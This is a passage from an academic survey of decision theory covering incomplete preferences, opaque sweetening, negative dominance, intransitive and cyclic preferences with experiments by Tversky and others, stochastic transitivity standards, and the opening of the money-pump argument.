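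Dorr and colleagues attribute the appeal of the small-improvement argument to vagueness. People sometimes say that a man is neither bald nor not bald, meaning that he isn't definitely either. "Neither career is better" may likewise mean only that neither is definitely better. Dorr and colleagues note that defenders of gaps in the ranking often hedge, as when Parfit wrote that there are "no precise truths" about some comparisons of pain. We also call things equal without meaning that any improvement would break the tie. If a hiring committee finds two CVs equally good, it would be pedantic to ask whether one more term of teaching would have decided the matter.

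Chang replies that hard comparisons don't feel like borderline cases. We can choose whether to call a man who is borderline bald "bald", but someone who can't tell which of two careers is better still has a real question to answer, and people who answer it differently have a substantive disagreement. Dorr and colleagues respond that the same is true when someone can't tell whether a career is good, even though "good" plainly has borderline cases.

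Even if Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl are right that English comparatives have no gaps, it isn't obvious how much follows for agents. They acknowledge that logicians use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", a relation with many gaps, but they don't count this use as a genuine comparative. "Ranked higher on every reasonable weighing" also has gaps, and an agent could care about that relation whatever "better" means. *Consequences of Comparability* extends their case to preference, credence and choice. But suppose a job applicant won't swap either of two jobs for the other, even when the one on offer comes with a small raise. An economist who wants to predict her choices has to model that pattern, whatever English speakers would call it.

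## Modelling and detecting incomplete preferences

An economist can keep most of the standard theory when predicting the choices of a job applicant with incomplete preferences. He gives her several utility functions instead of one, and assumes she weakly prefers one job to another only when every function gives the first at least as much utility as the second.

### Several utility functions at once

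Suppose three jobs have scores for pay and for interest. One of the applicant's functions counts pay twice (u₁ = 2 × pay + interest), and the other counts interest twice (u₂ = pay + 2 × interest).

| Job | Pay | Interest | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| A+ | 5.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so she prefers A+ to A. They rank A and B in opposite orders, so she has a preferential gap between A and B. The same is true of A+ and B. A large enough improvement to A would close the gap. For example, a job scoring 8 for pay and 4 for interest gets 20 and 16, which beats B on both functions.

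A single utility function can't show that an agent is unable to rank two options, as with the traveller who couldn't rank Bangkok. Aumann's theory of 1962 nevertheless used one. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok used a set of functions to prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that doesn't assume completeness. Suppose there is a finite list of prizes, and an agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a continuity condition. Then there is a set of utility functions such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another if and only if every function in the set gives the first at least as much expected utility as the second.

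Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, show that one can describe incomplete preferences by listing the gambles an agent would accept. An agent who will take neither side of a bet has a gap in their preferences.

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) suggest in *Constructive Decision Theory* that a set of utility functions may express a person's lack of confidence in her own tastes, perhaps because she hasn't had time to think them through. The same set can also describe an observer's ignorance of her preferences. Cailloux and Destercke review methods that keep every ranking consistent with what a client has said so far, and draw only the conclusions on which all those rankings agree. Such a method may leave A and B unranked even though the client has a firm preference that nobody has asked her about.

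### Choosing without a best option

An option is best if the agent weakly prefers it to every other option on offer, and unbeaten if she strictly prefers no other option to it. When her preferences are complete, the best options are exactly the unbeaten ones. When they have gaps, an option can be unbeaten without being best. For example, if she has a gap between jobs A and B and only those two are on offer, neither is best but both are unbeaten. As long as her strict preferences don't run in a circle, every finite menu contains at least one unbeaten option that she may choose, even if her preferences have gaps.

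The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which allows an option only if it is best according to at least one function. Suppose a third job, C, scores 3.5 for both pay and interest, and so gets 10.5 on both functions. Under Levi's rule she may take C when the only alternative is A, because C scores higher on u₂, or when it is B, because C scores higher on u₁. But if all three jobs are on offer, A is best on u₁ and B is best on u₂, so she must not take C, although neither A nor B beats it. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, finds it implausible that an option she may take over each rival separately should become forbidden when both are present.

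### What a choice can reveal

If the applicant must choose between A and B and takes B, she may prefer B, be indifferent, or have a preference gap. Repeating the choice helps only a little. If she takes A the next time, a fixed strict preference is unlikely, but she could still be indifferent, have a gap, or have a ranking that varies at random from one occasion to the next.

The small-improvement test gives better evidence, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* applies it to the options an agent is willing to take. But to identify those options, an observer has to watch her choose several times and assume that her tastes stay fixed, because an applicant with a complete ranking that changed from day to day would also take A+ on some days and B on others.

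Her choices from different starting points can also be evidence of incomplete preferences. Suppose she would refuse to leave A for B, and would have refused to leave B for A+ if she had started in B. No fixed, complete and transitive ranking of the jobs fits both refusals. The second would mean that B is at least as good as A+, and so better than A, in which case she should have left A for B. The economist Michael Mandler, whose work Lederman cites, has used incompleteness to explain why people stick with what they have. But people may also value a job more once it is theirs, or dislike the upheaval of moving. Staying in A and moving to A are then different options for her, and she may have a complete ranking of all such options.

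One could also see whether she will pay a small sum to postpone the decision. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer proposed in 2006 that economists should infer a gap in a person's preferences from such a payment. If she already knew which job she preferred, or was truly indifferent, waiting would gain her nothing. But she might also pay because she expects to learn something about the jobs, and someone with a complete ranking of outcomes can have the same reason.

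Paying to let a coin decide is harder to reconcile with the standard theory. To someone with a single utility function, a coin toss between A and B is worth the average of the two, so it can't be worth more than the better one, and a fee makes it worth less. The applicant with two functions may pay, because the toss is worth 11 on u₁ and 11.5 on u₂, and if the fee is small, neither A nor B beats it on both. But she doesn't have to pay, so refusing wouldn't show that she had no gap in her preferences. Paying wouldn't prove that she had one either, because, as Lederman points out, some people toss a coin to avoid deciding and others just like coin tosses. A person whose preferences are complete but violate independence may also prefer the toss to either prize.

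### Asking the same question twice

Cailloux and Destercke argue against completeness using experiments that ask the same question in two different ways. They count someone as having a preference only if her attraction to an option stays the same over a reasonable time and when irrelevant details of the context change.

In a 1988 study by Amos Tversky and colleagues, people considered two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. Of the 104 people who chose directly, 48 per cent took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people did a matching task, filling in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who says the partial clean-up would be as good as the complete one at $400,000 must prefer it at $250,000. Judged by their matching answers, only 12 per cent preferred the complete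 clean-up. If the two groups were alike, more than a third of people would give one ranking when choosing and the opposite ranking when matching.

Tversky and colleagues explained the difference with their prominence hypothesis, that people give more weight to the most prominent consideration, here pollution, when they choose than when they match. If that is right, choosing and matching may each produce a complete ranking, but the two rankings disagree. An economist can then keep completeness by saying that his theory is only about choice, as some psychologists do, but he can't expect it to predict answers to matching questions.

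Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, published in 1982, on treatments for lung cancer. Some people read that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 who have radiation therapy, all survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as numbers of deaths. Radiation was preferred by 18 per cent of those who read the survival figures and 44 per cent of those who read the numbers of deaths.

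Cailloux and Destercke would infer that many of these people had no clear preference between the treatments. Blume and colleagues explain such results without assuming a gap in preferences. In their theory, people choose between descriptions and may not notice that "90 live" and "10 die" describe the same event. Someone who treats the two as unrelated can satisfy all of the theory's axioms while switching treatments when the description changes. Both explanations fit the percentages, which don't show whether a small improvement to one treatment would have settled anyone's choice.

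Experimenters can also let people say that they can't compare two options, as Deparis and colleagues did in 2012. But someone who could compare them may give the same answer to save effort.

### The sweetened box

Gaps cause more trouble when outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher Caspar Hare showed this in 2010 with a puzzle called opaque sweetening. In Doody's version, from *Hard Choices Made Harder*, you have a gap between a ski trip and a beach holiday, and $20 isn't enough to close it. A coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for the ski trip and which holds one for the beach holiday. Somebody then adds $20 to the larger box.

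| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | ski trip + $20 | beach holiday + $20 |
| Larger box before the $20 | ski trip | beach holiday |
| Regular box | beach holiday | ski trip |

Without the money, each box gave you an even chance of either holiday, so it seems you should have been indifferent between them. The $20 improves the larger box however the coin landed, so you should prefer the larger box to the regular one.

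But if the coin landed heads, the larger box holds a ski trip and $20, which you don't prefer to the beach holiday in the other box. If it landed tails, the larger box holds the beach holiday and $20, which you don't prefer to the ski trip. You can therefore be certain that you don't prefer the larger box's contents to the other's, so it is strange if rationality requires you to take the larger box.

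Representing preferences by several utility functions supports taking the money. On each function, the holiday in either box has the same average value, and the $20 adds to it, so the box with the money ranks higher on all of them. Ralf Bader defends the same verdict in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). He relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer. On the other side, Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that what we care about is getting better outcomes, and that a theory shouldn't require a choice we know will not bring one. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defended a similar principle that year.

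One argument for their side is that you may adopt the attitude you know you would have if you could see into both boxes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that this can't be right in general. Suppose one ticket pays an extra dollar on heads and another pays it on tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you know you won't be after the toss.

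They also argue directly that you should be indifferent between the boxes before the sweetening. Suppose you can't rank an apple against an orange, but poison is worse than either in every way. A die decides which you get:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| Gamble 2 | poison | orange | apple |
| Gamble 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| Gamble 4 | orange | apple | poison |

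Each gamble differs from the one above only by swapping the poison with one of the fruits. You can easily rank poison against fruit, so incomparability should not stop you from being indifferent to which equally likely number brings which. You are therefore indifferent between gambles 1 and 4, which give the same result on a 5 or 6 and otherwise differ only in swapping the apple and the orange. If we can ignore the cases where two gambles give the same result, you must be indifferent to that swap too, although you can't rank the fruits.

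To resist this, an opponent would have to give up transitivity, the rule about ignoring shared results, or the ordinary treatment of chances even where preferences have no gaps. Giving up the last has odd results. According to Lederman, the best worked-out theory on the opponents' side is one that Hare described and rejected. It allows a collector of marbles and matchsticks to refuse a coin toss that would win her 100 matchsticks on heads and lose her one on tails, because she may use a different utility function for each side of the coin. For heads, she can use one that values the 100 matchsticks at only 0.1, and for tails, one that values the lost matchstick at 0.999.

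### Gambles that beat an option none of their prizes beats

Lederman's collector, Mira, has a harder problem. She has a gap between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. If a coin toss decides which trade she makes, she gains one matchstick and one marble on average, which she would gladly accept as a gift. Lederman's principle of negative dominance says that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. Mira prefers neither trade to keeping what she has, so the principle implies that she should not prefer the coin toss either.

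Independence implies that she should, if she values each additional matchstick as much as the last, does the same for marbles, and neither likes nor dislikes risk. The pair (4, −2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.

1. Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0). The same goes for an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By independence, she is also indifferent between keeping what she has and a gamble with equal chances of all four results.
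3. Now improve that gamble by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She prefers the improved gamble to keeping what she has.
4. Two of its results, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), average (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), average (4, −2). Only one good varies within each pair, so she is indifferent between an even chance of the pair and its average. By independence, she is then indifferent between the improved gamble and the coin toss over the two trades.

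She must therefore prefer the coin toss to keeping what she has. The applicant's case is similar. A toss-up between A and B is worth 11 on one function and 11.5 on the other, so it beats C's 10.5 on both, although neither A nor B alone does. Lederman proves that the conflict doesn't depend on the assumption about risk either, since it remains for agents who dislike risk or who value each additional marble less than the last.

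Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance. They compare a job paying $160,000 with 35 days' holiday to a mystery package, which is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, so it seems reasonable to prefer the $160,000 job, even for someone who can't rank it against either of the mystery package's possible outcomes. In their view, she needn't care whether one prize is better than another overall, because she cares about money and holidays. Lederman is less comfortable with this, since Mira must then prefer a gamble for some reason other than preferring any of its prizes.

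He explores giving up independence instead. In his theory, Mira must value a gamble at its average when she can rank all its prizes against one another. This requirement applies to a coin toss between gaining four of each good and losing two of each, but not to the toss that decides between the two trades. The theory is consistent with negative dominance and stochastic dominance, so it still implies that you should take the sweetened box. Strangely, though, Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and either of the gambles in step 1, yet not between keeping what she has and a coin toss to decide which of them to play. Lederman has no explanation for this comparable to the usual explanation of the Allais paradox, that people value security. He has also found no simple utility formula for such preferences.

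Giving up independence would not remove every conflict. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) derive one about value without using independence. Suppose Ann and Ben could each live as an artist or as a banker, neither life is better, and slightly improving the artist's life wouldn't change this.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann is an artist, Ben a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben an artist |
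| Lottery 2 | Both are artists, with slightly better lives | Both are bankers |

Each person has an even chance of each career in both lotteries, but the artist's life is slightly better in lottery 2. That makes lottery 2 better for both Ann and Ben, so it seems better overall. Yet if the two lives can't be ranked, neither result of lottery 2 is better than either result of lottery 1, and negative dominance implies that lottery 2 isn't better. Some egalitarians object that judging lotteries by each person's chances ignores how equal people end up. That objection gives them little reason to favour lottery 1, since Ann and Ben always have equal lives in lottery 2.

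Tarsney and colleagues first present this as an argument that all lives can be ranked. But they think that anyone who wants to keep the gaps should replace negative dominance with a weaker principle. Under this principle, one lottery can be better than another only if, on every acceptable way of filling in the gaps, some result of the first is better than some result of the second. Lottery 2 meets this condition because two slightly better-off artists are better than one artist and one banker if the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, and two bankers are better if it isn't. The applicant's toss-up also meets it, since A is better than C on u₁ and B is better than C on u₂.

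This suits people who think, like Broome, that one option is better but it is indeterminate which. It is less useful to those who agree with Raz that there is no ranking to find. They would still have to explain why Mira should be bound by what all the complete rankings agree on, when none of those rankings is hers.

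## Preferences that run in a circle

Mira's preferences can be transitive despite their gaps. An agent whose preferences have no gaps may instead have a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function represents these preferences, and whichever option she takes, she would rather have another. Redescribing the options can remove any cycle, as it did for Maurice's holidays, so the important questions are whether people have cycles when the descriptions stay fixed, and whether those cycles are ever reasonable.

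### Counting wins and ignoring small differences

Suppose a woman gives three flats a score from 1 to 3 for size, location and quiet.

| Flat | Size | Location | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose someone compares three flats, two at a time, on size, quiet and location, and prefers whichever wins on more criteria. She prefers A to B because it is larger and quieter, B to C because it is larger and better located, and C to A because it is better located and quieter, so her preferences form a cycle.

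Her rule ignores how much a flat wins by. In every comparison, the winner is one point ahead on two criteria and two points behind on the third. If she added up the points, each flat would get 6 and she would be indifferent between them. But adding them makes sense only if a point for quiet is worth as much as a point for size, and she doesn't have to decide that if she just counts wins. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that preferences based on many criteria can be expected to run in circles. He concluded that in many economic situations utility theory can't describe people's preferences even approximately.

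Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes another rule that produces cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence, but she knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQs differ by more than 3 points, she prefers the one with the higher IQ. Otherwise she prefers the one with more experience. Suppose X has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Y has 123 and four years, and Z has 126 and two years. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of their experience, but she prefers Z to X because their IQs differ by 6 points. Each comparison looks sensible, but the two 3-point differences she ignores add up to a difference she thinks is important.

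### Regret

In regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed, someone choosing between two bets thinks about what she would have won with the other. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, write Φ(x, y) for the advantage of getting x when the other bet would have paid y. Getting y when the other bet would have paid x is an equally large disadvantage, so Φ(y, x) = −Φ(x, y). She averages Φ over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, and takes the first bet if the average is positive.

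If Φ(x, y) were simply u(x) − u(y), she would be maximising expected utility. Regret theory assumes instead that a large difference counts for more than the smaller differences that make it up. For any three sums of money x > y > z,

Φ(x, z) > Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z).

Let the flats' scores be the payoffs of three bets, in hundreds of dollars, with each column of the table equally likely. Suppose that Φ is the square of the difference between two payoffs, with a minus sign when the first is smaller. In a choice between A and B, A is ahead by 1 in two columns and behind by 2 in the third. This gives 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so she prefers B. By the same calculation, she prefers C to B and A to C. Her cycle runs in the opposite direction to the flat-hunter's because squaring makes one difference of 2 outweigh two differences of 1. All three bets offer the same chances of winning $100, $200 or $300, so anyone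 who valued each bet separately would be indifferent between them.

Cycles are hard to avoid in a theory of this kind. According to *Transitive regret*, people who choose by anticipated regret must have intransitive preferences unless they are maximising expected utility. (Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, argue that such people need not fall victim to a money pump.)

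Psychologists had already found that people often put a higher price on a long shot than on a safer bet, but take the safer bet when offered both. This could mean that their preferences run in a circle, or people might use different methods for pricing and choosing. Loomes and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which people only chose between pairs of bets, and still found cycles, mostly in the direction that regret theory predicts.

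*Non-transitive Choice* (Humphrey, 1998) discusses a later experiment by Starmer and Sugden with three bets: a 30 per cent chance of £18, a 60 per cent chance of £8, and £4 for certain. In the predicted cycle, people choose the £8 bet over the £18 bet, the certain £4 over the £8 bet, and the £18 bet over the certain £4. In one group, 12.2 per cent of people showed this cycle and 2.2 per cent showed the reverse. Careless mistakes would not obviously favour one direction so strongly.

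The layout of the questions may have contributed. One question listed the £8 prize in two columns and another listed it in one, and people may give a prize more weight when they see it twice. When Starmer and Sugden removed this difference, the figures hardly changed (11.1 and 3.3 per cent). But Humphrey points out that a different group of people, who seem to have been more cautious, answered the revised questions. In his own experiment, splitting a prize had some effect but couldn't account for all the cycles. In both of Starmer and Sugden's groups, about 85 per cent of people gave transitive answers to these questions.

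### A thousand small steps

The flat-hunter and the employer might change their rules once they noticed the cycle. Some philosophers have described cycles that they think a person could reasonably keep.

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting, for which he gets $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. At 1,000 he would have $10 million but be in so much pain that he would gladly return it to get back to 0. Quinn thought these preferences were quite natural. He concluded that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he would prefer to go one setting further when he got there.

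Chrisoula Andreou has used the case as a model of procrastination, where one more evening off never seems to do any harm. *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) replies that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to act on them, so someone who keeps putting things off need not be imprudent.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. If the man feels no discomfort at 0, and every setting feels the same as the one before, then he feels none at 1, none at 2, and so on up to 1,000. Since he is in agony at 1,000, at least one step must change how he feels.

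They suggest that the same setting may feel different at different times, so that moving up one setting changes the probability of each feeling. At setting 10 he might be comfortable 82 per cent of the time and slightly uncomfortable 18 per cent of the time, while at setting 11 the figures are 81 and 19. He might never notice this difference by switching between the two settings. But once he knows the figures, he can ask whether $10,000 is worth a little more discomfort for the rest of his life, and at some setting he may decide that it isn't.

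In 1996 Erik Carlson revised the case so that a step can hurt slightly more, though never enough to outweigh $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that the man is now reasoning like Tversky's employer, because he treats each of a thousand small increases in pain as no increase. They think a rational person would revise his preferences once he saw what this led to.

One could also argue that if the comfort he loses over the full thousand steps is worth more than $10 million to him, the average loss per step is worth more than $10,000, so at least one step is a bad trade. This assumes that the loss at each step has a fixed value and that these values add up. Someone who thinks that pain matters more in some comparisons than in others will reject that assumption.

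Larry Temkin thinks circular preferences can be rational. In the 1990s he and Stuart Rachels described sequences of pains in which every step makes a real difference. A sequence might begin with a year of torture, followed by two years of slightly milder pain, then four years of pain slightly milder still, and so on down to an immensely long life with a mild headache. Each step seems to make things worse, because the pain lasts twice as long and is only slightly milder. Yet the mild headache, however long it lasts, seems better than the year of torture. If all these judgements are true, "better than" itself runs in a circle, and a person whose preferences did the same would be making no mistake.

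Temkin explains the cycle by arguing that different considerations matter in different comparisons. When two pains are almost equally intense, the longer one is worse, but when they are as different as torture and a headache, intensity matters far more than length. On this view, no single number measures how bad a pain is, because its badness depends partly on what we compare it with.

### Whether "better than" can be circular

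John Broome holds that such a cycle is impossible because of what "better than" means. "Better" means "more good", and for any quality, if A has more of it than B, and B has more of it than C, then A has more of it than C. A person who judges that A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A has therefore made a mistake, just as she would have if she had judged each one "heavier" than the next.

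Broome's argument doesn't identify the mistake. It is also about the word "better", so Temkin could restate his cases in terms of what we have most reason to choose. English grammar doesn't guarantee that reasons for choosing between pairs of options will produce a ranking. To reply, Broome would have to add that we always have most reason to choose what is better.

Other critics look for the mistake in the final comparison. If the headache starts at one year and doubles in length 50 times, it lasts more than a quadrillion years, about 80,000 times the age of the universe. Broome and others don't trust anyone's intuitions about numbers that large. When we imagine the headache, we probably imagine it lasting a few decades, or at most a time too long to picture, and a quadrillion years doesn't feel a billion times worse than a million. With only 20 doublings, the headache would last about a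 million years, but each step would have to take away more of the pain, so it would be less obvious that each was a change for the worse.

Another diagnosis is that the sequence resembles the puzzle of the heap. "Unbearable" is vague, and somewhere between torture and a headache the pain stops being unbearable. If ending unbearable pain is worth any amount of extra time in milder pain, then one of the steps makes things better, and we may miss it only because the boundary is unclear. Temkin rejects the comparison because the puzzle depends on one grain making no difference, whereas he says that each of his steps makes a large difference by doubling how long the pain lasts.

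Anyone who keeps transitivity must either accept that the headache is worse than the torture or find a step at which doubling the pain's length doesn't make up for a slight reduction in its intensity. Both are hard to believe. But under Temkin's alternative, someone choosing from the whole sequence might have no best option, since every pain on the list would be worse than some other.

### Tversky's gamblers

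Tversky wanted to know whether people would actually choose in a circle, and he designed five bets to tempt them.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed each prize as a number but each probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring bets and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between bets a and e and take the better odds.

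Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of bets. Tversky counted a student as preferring one bet to another if they chose it more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight had intransitive preferences, and Tversky found the result statistically significant for five of them. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time.

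Another student explained afterwards that he took the higher prize when the bets were close together and the better odds when they were far apart. Tversky asked whether this might lead to intransitivity. "I do not think so, but I am not sure," the student replied. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

Because Tversky picked his participants, the experiment provides little evidence about how common cycles are. In a short test of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these bets, but only 6 did when he made the differences in probability larger.

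### How consistent must a person be?

None of Tversky's eight students always made the same choice from every pair. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that his majority standard can make a person with transitive preferences look intransitive. In their example, a student offers his professor a choice of two meeting places three times a week. Two-thirds of the time she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is transitive every day, but the three rankings together produce a majority cycle, just as the rankings of three voters can.

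When people choose differently between the same options on different occasions, researchers testing for transitivity need to specify which choice percentages are consistent with transitive preferences. Suppose someone chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time. Three common standards set different minimums for how often she must choose A over C to count as transitive.

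| Standard | How often she must choose A over C | Minimum here |
|---|---|---|
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the larger of the other two percentages, if both are 50 or more | 70% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half the time, if the other two percentages are 50 or more | 50% |
| Mixture of rankings | At least as often as the sum of the other two percentages, minus 100 | 40% |

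The mixture standard assumes that every choice follows some transitive ranking, which may change from one occasion to the next. Our chooser ranks B above A on 30 per cent of occasions and C above B on 30 per cent. Together these make up at most 60 per cent of occasions, so on at least 40 per cent she ranks A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. She ranks A above C on exactly 40 per cent if her ranking is A-B-C on 40 per cent of occasions, B-C-A on 30 per cent and C-A-B on 30 per cent. With up to five options, choices fit some mixture of rankings whenever every set of three meets the minimums calculated in this way. With more options, they must also meet other conditions.

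The mixture standard can be stricter than the weak standard. If both percentages were 90 instead of 70, the mixture standard would require her to choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, while the weak standard would require only 50. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give cases that meet one standard but not the other. Percentages of 100, 100 and 50 satisfy the weak standard but fit no mixture of rankings, while 60, 60 and 40 fit a mixture but violate the weak standard.

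A preferential gap can also look like a cycle. Suppose the job applicant always chooses A+ over A, but picks at random between B and either of them. She chooses A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time, so the weak standard requires her to choose A over A+ at least half the time. She never does. Her choices do fit a mixture of two rankings, each used half the time, one with B above both A and A+ and the other with B below both. Tversky's students had to choose one bet every time, so they could not say that they were undecided.

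### One score for each option

Many researchers use a stricter kind of model, in which every option has one fixed score and random noise accounts for any inconsistency in choices. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed one in 1927. Each time a person chooses, a random amount drawn from a bell curve raises or lowers each option's score, and the person takes the option with the higher total. In the simplest version, the random amounts are independent and equally variable for every option.

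The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is very similar but has a simpler formula. If the scores of A and B are θ_A and θ_B, then

P(A over B) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B).

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If two options have equal scores, each wins half the time, and the wider the gap, the more often the higher-scoring option wins.

Such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. When those two chances are both 70 per cent, the models predict a higher chance for A over C than the 70 per cent minimum. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 70 per cent chance means odds of 7 to 3, and the odds multiply along the chain, so A beats C at odds of 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent of the time. The simplest Thurstone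 model gives about 85 per cent.

Fixed scores plus noise put the options in some order on each occasion, so these models also satisfy the mixture standard. A general random utility model allows any mixture of rankings, including those in which the options' utilities rise and fall together. On the professor's Wednesdays, for example, the library is closest and the coffee shop comes second, because both depend on where she is teaching. Independent noise around fixed scores can't reproduce her choices. (Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use "random utility model" only for the narrower kind with independent, identically distributed noise.)

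A looser version of the Bradley-Terry model gives a person several lists of scores, and she draws one at random for each choice. Choices made from any single list satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the combined choices may not.

### Looking again at the evidence

By 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had shown that Tversky's statistical test was wrong. With the correct test, only one of the eight students he tested significantly violated even the weak standard. Regenwetter and colleagues tested the same data against mixtures of rankings and also found one significant violation.

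They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They converted Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars and added two sets of bets, one with equal average winnings and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices. One student significantly violated the mixture standard for both sets of cash bets, and nobody did for the other prizes. Of the 54 sets of choices (one for each student and type of bet), 23 fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly.

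To check that their test wasn't too easy to pass, the researchers simulated choices from 1,000 sets of probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce. The test rejected about 77 per cent of them, so it would probably have detected many students who chose in some quite different way. When the researchers reanalysed 107 earlier data sets that pooled many people's answers, only four showed significant violations of transitivity. A study of birds was less favourable to transitivity, as four of the 12 birds violated it significantly.

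Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. By the mixture standard, that doesn't prove that any of them ever had a cyclic preference. But Tversky's rule about small differences explains why the cycles run in the direction he predicted, whereas a mixture of rankings can fit the choices without explaining that direction.

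Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed bets around the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, which can be shown with three lotteries that each have three equally likely prizes. The first pays $2, $4 or $9, the second $1, $6 or $8, and the third $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average, but if each is drawn separately, the first has a five-in-nine chance of paying more than the second, the second has the same chance against the third, and so does the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna found that with such bets a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they considered explanations based on varying but transitive preferences.

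Passing the mixture test doesn't prove that a person's preferences are transitive either. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and has the reverse preferences the other half. Her preferences are never transitive, but she chooses each option from each pair half the time and so passes all three tests. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data too, though they prefer the simpler explanation.

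In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) questions the assumption that people draw a new preference ranking for every choice. He instead assumes that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a block of trials and that random errors cause any variation within the block. Researchers can then compare the person's choices within each block, where a real cycle should keep reappearing, instead of averaging over all the blocks, which would hide it.

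## Whether exploitation forces an agent to obey the axioms

There is an old argument that nobody should have cyclic preferences, because a trader can take money from anyone who does. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published it in 1955, crediting the idea to Norman Dalkey. In the version that opens Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title.

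The dean charges her $20 each time to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the offer she started with and $60 less, and she would pay to repeat the exchanges. Psychologists in 1965 called someone in her position a money pump.

### Seeing the trades coming

The academic loses her money only because she considers one trade at a time. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty describes the common response that she may see the exploitation coming and refuse to trade at all.

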